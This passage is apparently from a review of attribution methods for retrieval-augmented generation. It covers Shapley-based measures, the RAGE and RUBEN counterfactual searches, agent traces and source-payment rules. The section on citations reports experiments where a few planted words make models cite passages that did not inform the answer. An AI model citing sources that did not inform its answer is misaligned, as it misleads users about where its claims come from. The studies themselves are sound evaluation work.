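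The retriever scores showed signs of keyword matching. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the highest-scored words for Arctic Embed 2 and about 50% for DRAGON. On PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, 99% of the query words were among the top half of document tokens for DRAGON but only 30% for Arctic Embed 2, so the evidence for keyword matching is much stronger for DRAGON.

In one case, the question was who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The retriever's scores were concentrated on "ancient time" and punctuation, which suggests why it returned passages about Egyptian pharaohs whose reference lists included books with "Ancient Times" in the title. The generator replied that the documents did not contain the answer, but still correctly named William Blake.

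To compare the two steps, Randl and colleagues counted how often the document that the retriever ranked first was not among the three that most influenced the answer. They call this "wasted retrieval". The results for DRAGON were:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (single facts) | 77.5% | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| TREC CAsT (conversations) | 40.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
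| QAMPARI (several answers) | 23.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |

If the order of influence were random, the document the retriever ranked first out of ten would fall outside the three most influential 70% of the time. On PopQA, the retriever's top-ranked document was therefore no more likely than a random one to be among the three most influential for Llama and Qwen. On the other two datasets, the retriever's ranking matched the documents' influence on the generator much more than chance would predict.

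The word "wasted" may also be too strong. In one PopQA example, all ten passages came from the article about one film. If one passage states the answer and the other nine have scores near zero, the order of those nine is mostly noise. The model may also have been able to answer without the passages, in which case none of them would have much influence.

Randl and colleagues also propose a measure of agreement called WARG (Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator). It first converts the documents' positive Shapley values into shares of the total. With n documents, it counts a document as used if its share is greater than 1.5/n, which is 15% for ten documents. If h documents were used, then

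WARG = (mean retrieval score of used documents − mean of the rest) / (mean of the h highest retrieval scores − mean of the rest)

The result is limited to values between −1 and 1. Suppose five documents have retrieval scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the answer uses two of them:

| Retrieval ranks of the documents used | WARG |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 |
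| 4 and 5 | −1 |

This measure can fail when several documents contain the same evidence. If seven of ten documents repeat the same fact and each receives an equal share of the credit, about 14%, none of them counts as used and WARG is undefined.

Correct answers had a high WARG more than twice as often as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as often on QAMPARI. WARG may therefore help an operator find questions the system is likely to get wrong. But it measures only whether the two steps agree, so a wrong answer based on the retriever's first choice can also have a WARG of 1.

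The documents were short, averaging 50 to 90 words, and the generators were small. The prompt also stated that the documents were in order of relevance, which may have encouraged the generators to rely on the first ones. Randl and colleagues did not test systems with a second ranking model or agents that search repeatedly.

### Which sets of sources change the answer?

Shapley values give each document a single score, which can hide whether two documents are substitutes or complements. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, instead search for the smallest change to the set of sources that changes the answer. One search removes sources from the full set, and another adds sources to an empty set. Both try single sources first, then pairs, then larger groups. Within each size, they start with the groups that seem most relevant, based on attention weights or retrieval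 scores.

RAGE also tests the order of the sources. In one example, a user asks who is the best of three tennis players, and each document ranks them by a different statistic. The model, Llama 2 7B, answers "Roger Federer" because of the first document, which ranks players by matches won. When that document moves to second place, the answer becomes "Novak Djokovic". A test that only removes documents could not have found this effect. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so RAGE starts with the orders closest to the original and stops when one changes the answer.

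After trying many combinations, RAGE lists any source that was present every time the model gave a particular answer. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *RUBEN*, look for a different kind of rule: if these sources are in the prompt, the output always meets a stated condition, whichever other retrieved sources are there. They keep only minimal rules, from which no source can be dropped. For the three library passages, the results would be:

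| | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest removal that loses the answer | A and B together | A alone or B alone |
| Smallest addition to an empty prompt that gives the answer | A alone or B alone | A and B together |
| Sources present whenever the model gives the answer | None | A and B |
| Minimal "if present, then always" rules | If A; if B | If A and B |

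Each row distinguishes two cases with identical Shapley values. The third row identifies sources that were necessary, and the fourth identifies those that were sufficient.

RUBEN's search begins with all the sources and removes them one at a time. A rule has to hold whatever other sources are added, so if a set fails to produce the output, no smaller set within it can be a rule, and the program can skip them all. A single conflicting document can therefore eliminate every rule. If D were in the prompt with A, B and C, the probability of the original answer would be 0.4. If the condition is a probability above 0.5, the full set fails and there are no rules, even though A alone still gives 0.9.

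Rules can change between runs if the model samples its answers. RAGE has a similar weakness because it compares the wording of answers, ignoring only capitalisation and punctuation, so it can mistake a rewording for a new answer. Both methods also take the retrieved documents as given.

### What a trace can settle

A trace can show where a document was discarded. For the library question, it might record the search query, the four retrieval scores and the cut after the third passage. This would show that the retriever found D and the system discarded it at the cut. It would not show why the retriever scored C higher than D or why the language model generated those search terms.

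Traces are especially useful for studying agents, in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses tools. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 runs of an agent based on o4-mini that handled airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and checked it for six kinds of fault. One was inconsistent state tracking, as when an agent continues to act on outdated information.

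| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 6 | 10 | 37.5% |
| No inconsistency found | 25 | 9 | 73.5% |

The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the paper. They imply 31 successful runs, although the paper reports 28 elsewhere. The difference in success rates would be statistically significant if this were the only fault tested, but it is not significant after correcting for the six faults tested.

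The link may not be causal either, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge. Difficult tasks could cause both the inconsistencies and the failures. Runs labelled as having incorrect tool calls succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for runs without that label. Incorrect calls are unlikely to help, so this association probably isn't causal. More plausibly, GPT-5 flagged minor errors from which the agent recovered. On a second benchmark of 33 web tasks, state tracking had no clear link with success, but only two runs succeeded, which is too few to conclude much.

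The researchers also used SHAP and concluded that it could rank the faults by overall importance but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong. This is weak evidence against SHAP because they applied it to a logistic regression trained to predict success from GPT-5's six yes-or-no labels, not to the agent itself. The labels contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. A fairer test would take one of the agent's decisions, such as a call to the wrong tool, and attribute its probability to the text in the agent's context at the time.

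An investigator can use a trace to find the step to test, then run an experiment by restarting the system from that step with one thing changed. For example, if a search query contains a brand that the user never mentioned, the investigator could have the model write the query several times with and several times without an earlier search result that names the brand. If the brand appears much less often without that result, the result contributed to the model including it. This works only if the trace includes everything the model received.

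### Why a citation is not enough

A model generates a citation in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the citation may not show where a statement came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also have been retrieved and have causally influenced the statement.

A deletion test can miss that effect when another document states the same fact, as A and B do. Wallat and colleagues expect that altering the relevant information in a cited document will lead the model either to change its statement or to reach it another way, such as from a different document. An unchanged answer therefore does not by itself show that a citation was unfaithful.

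Their experiment tested whether citations follow matching words. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, added it to a document that had nothing to do with the phrase, and ran the model again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document and 57% of the time if it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited. The 57% measures how often a planted phrase drew a citation, so the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be quite different.

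Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

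The model cited documents because of a planted phrase in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a fourth set that used other web pages. Without the phrase, it never cited those documents for the same statement, apart from in a few answers that repeated a sentence. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no better. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more.

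Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model could have learned Ledger's name from the article and attached the wrong citation, or it could have known the name from training. But the test does show that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites, so a citation alone is poor evidence that the cited passage influenced the answer.

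### Paying sources is a different problem

A search company that wants to pay publishers needs a rule for dividing the money. *MaxShapley* proposes one, with the stated aim of compensating them fairly. From its scores for how well each source supports each key point of the answer, it calculates the value of a set of sources S:

U(S) = Σ wⱼ × max vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is the support that source i gives to point j, the maximum is over the sources in S, and wⱼ is the weight of the point. Only the best support for each point counts.

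This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose the year is the only key point, and the support scores are 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. A and B both provide the first 0.8, so they split it equally. Only A provides the remaining 0.2, so A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 and C gets 0.

The method saves a lot of computation by never running the search model on subsets of the sources. On one set of questions that each require several facts, it used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values for answer quality. Its top sources closely matched those that people had marked as relevant (0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens for similar quality.

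MaxShapley's scores for A and B would not change if the model had ignored both passages and recalled the year from training. This would be a serious fault in a causal explanation, but a payment rule may reasonably reward publishers whose pages support the answer, whether or not the model used them. Even as a payment rule, however, MaxShapley wrongly rewards a page that supports a false statement, and it can never give a negative score to a page that made the answer worse. It can also reward duplication. If A's publisher got a second copy of its page into the prompt, the two copies would together earn 0.73, instead of 0.6 for one copy.

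### Which evidence answers which question?

The available evidence depends on who is investigating. Users usually see only the answer and its citations. An operator can log and repeat every step, unless it buys its search results from another company. Outside auditors can sometimes see queries and results through an API, as in the replay of ChatGPT's searches, but most experiments on the retriever require the operator's cooperation.

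| Question about a document | Evidence that can answer it | User | Operator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why was it retrieved? | The search queries and results, with attribution applied to the retriever | Sees the queries at most | Needs logs and the retriever's weights | Can use queries and results from an API, but needs the weights for gradients |
| Why was it ranked here? | Attribution of the score gap or the order, checked by editing the query or document | Cannot tell | Needs the scores from every ranking step | Needs a way to run the ranker on edited text |
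| Why was it left out? | A trace showing where it dropped out, then edits that would have kept it in | Sees only that the answer does not cite it | Needs logs that include discarded documents | Needs the same logs and a way to run the ranker |
| Why was it cited? | A check that it supports the statement, then reruns with the document altered or removed | Can check support only | Needs the exact prompt and the generator | Needs the exact prompt and access to the same generator |
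| What if it were missing? | Repeated runs of the whole search with the document deleted from the collection | Cannot test | Needs a test copy of the index | Needs the operator to run the test or provide a copy |
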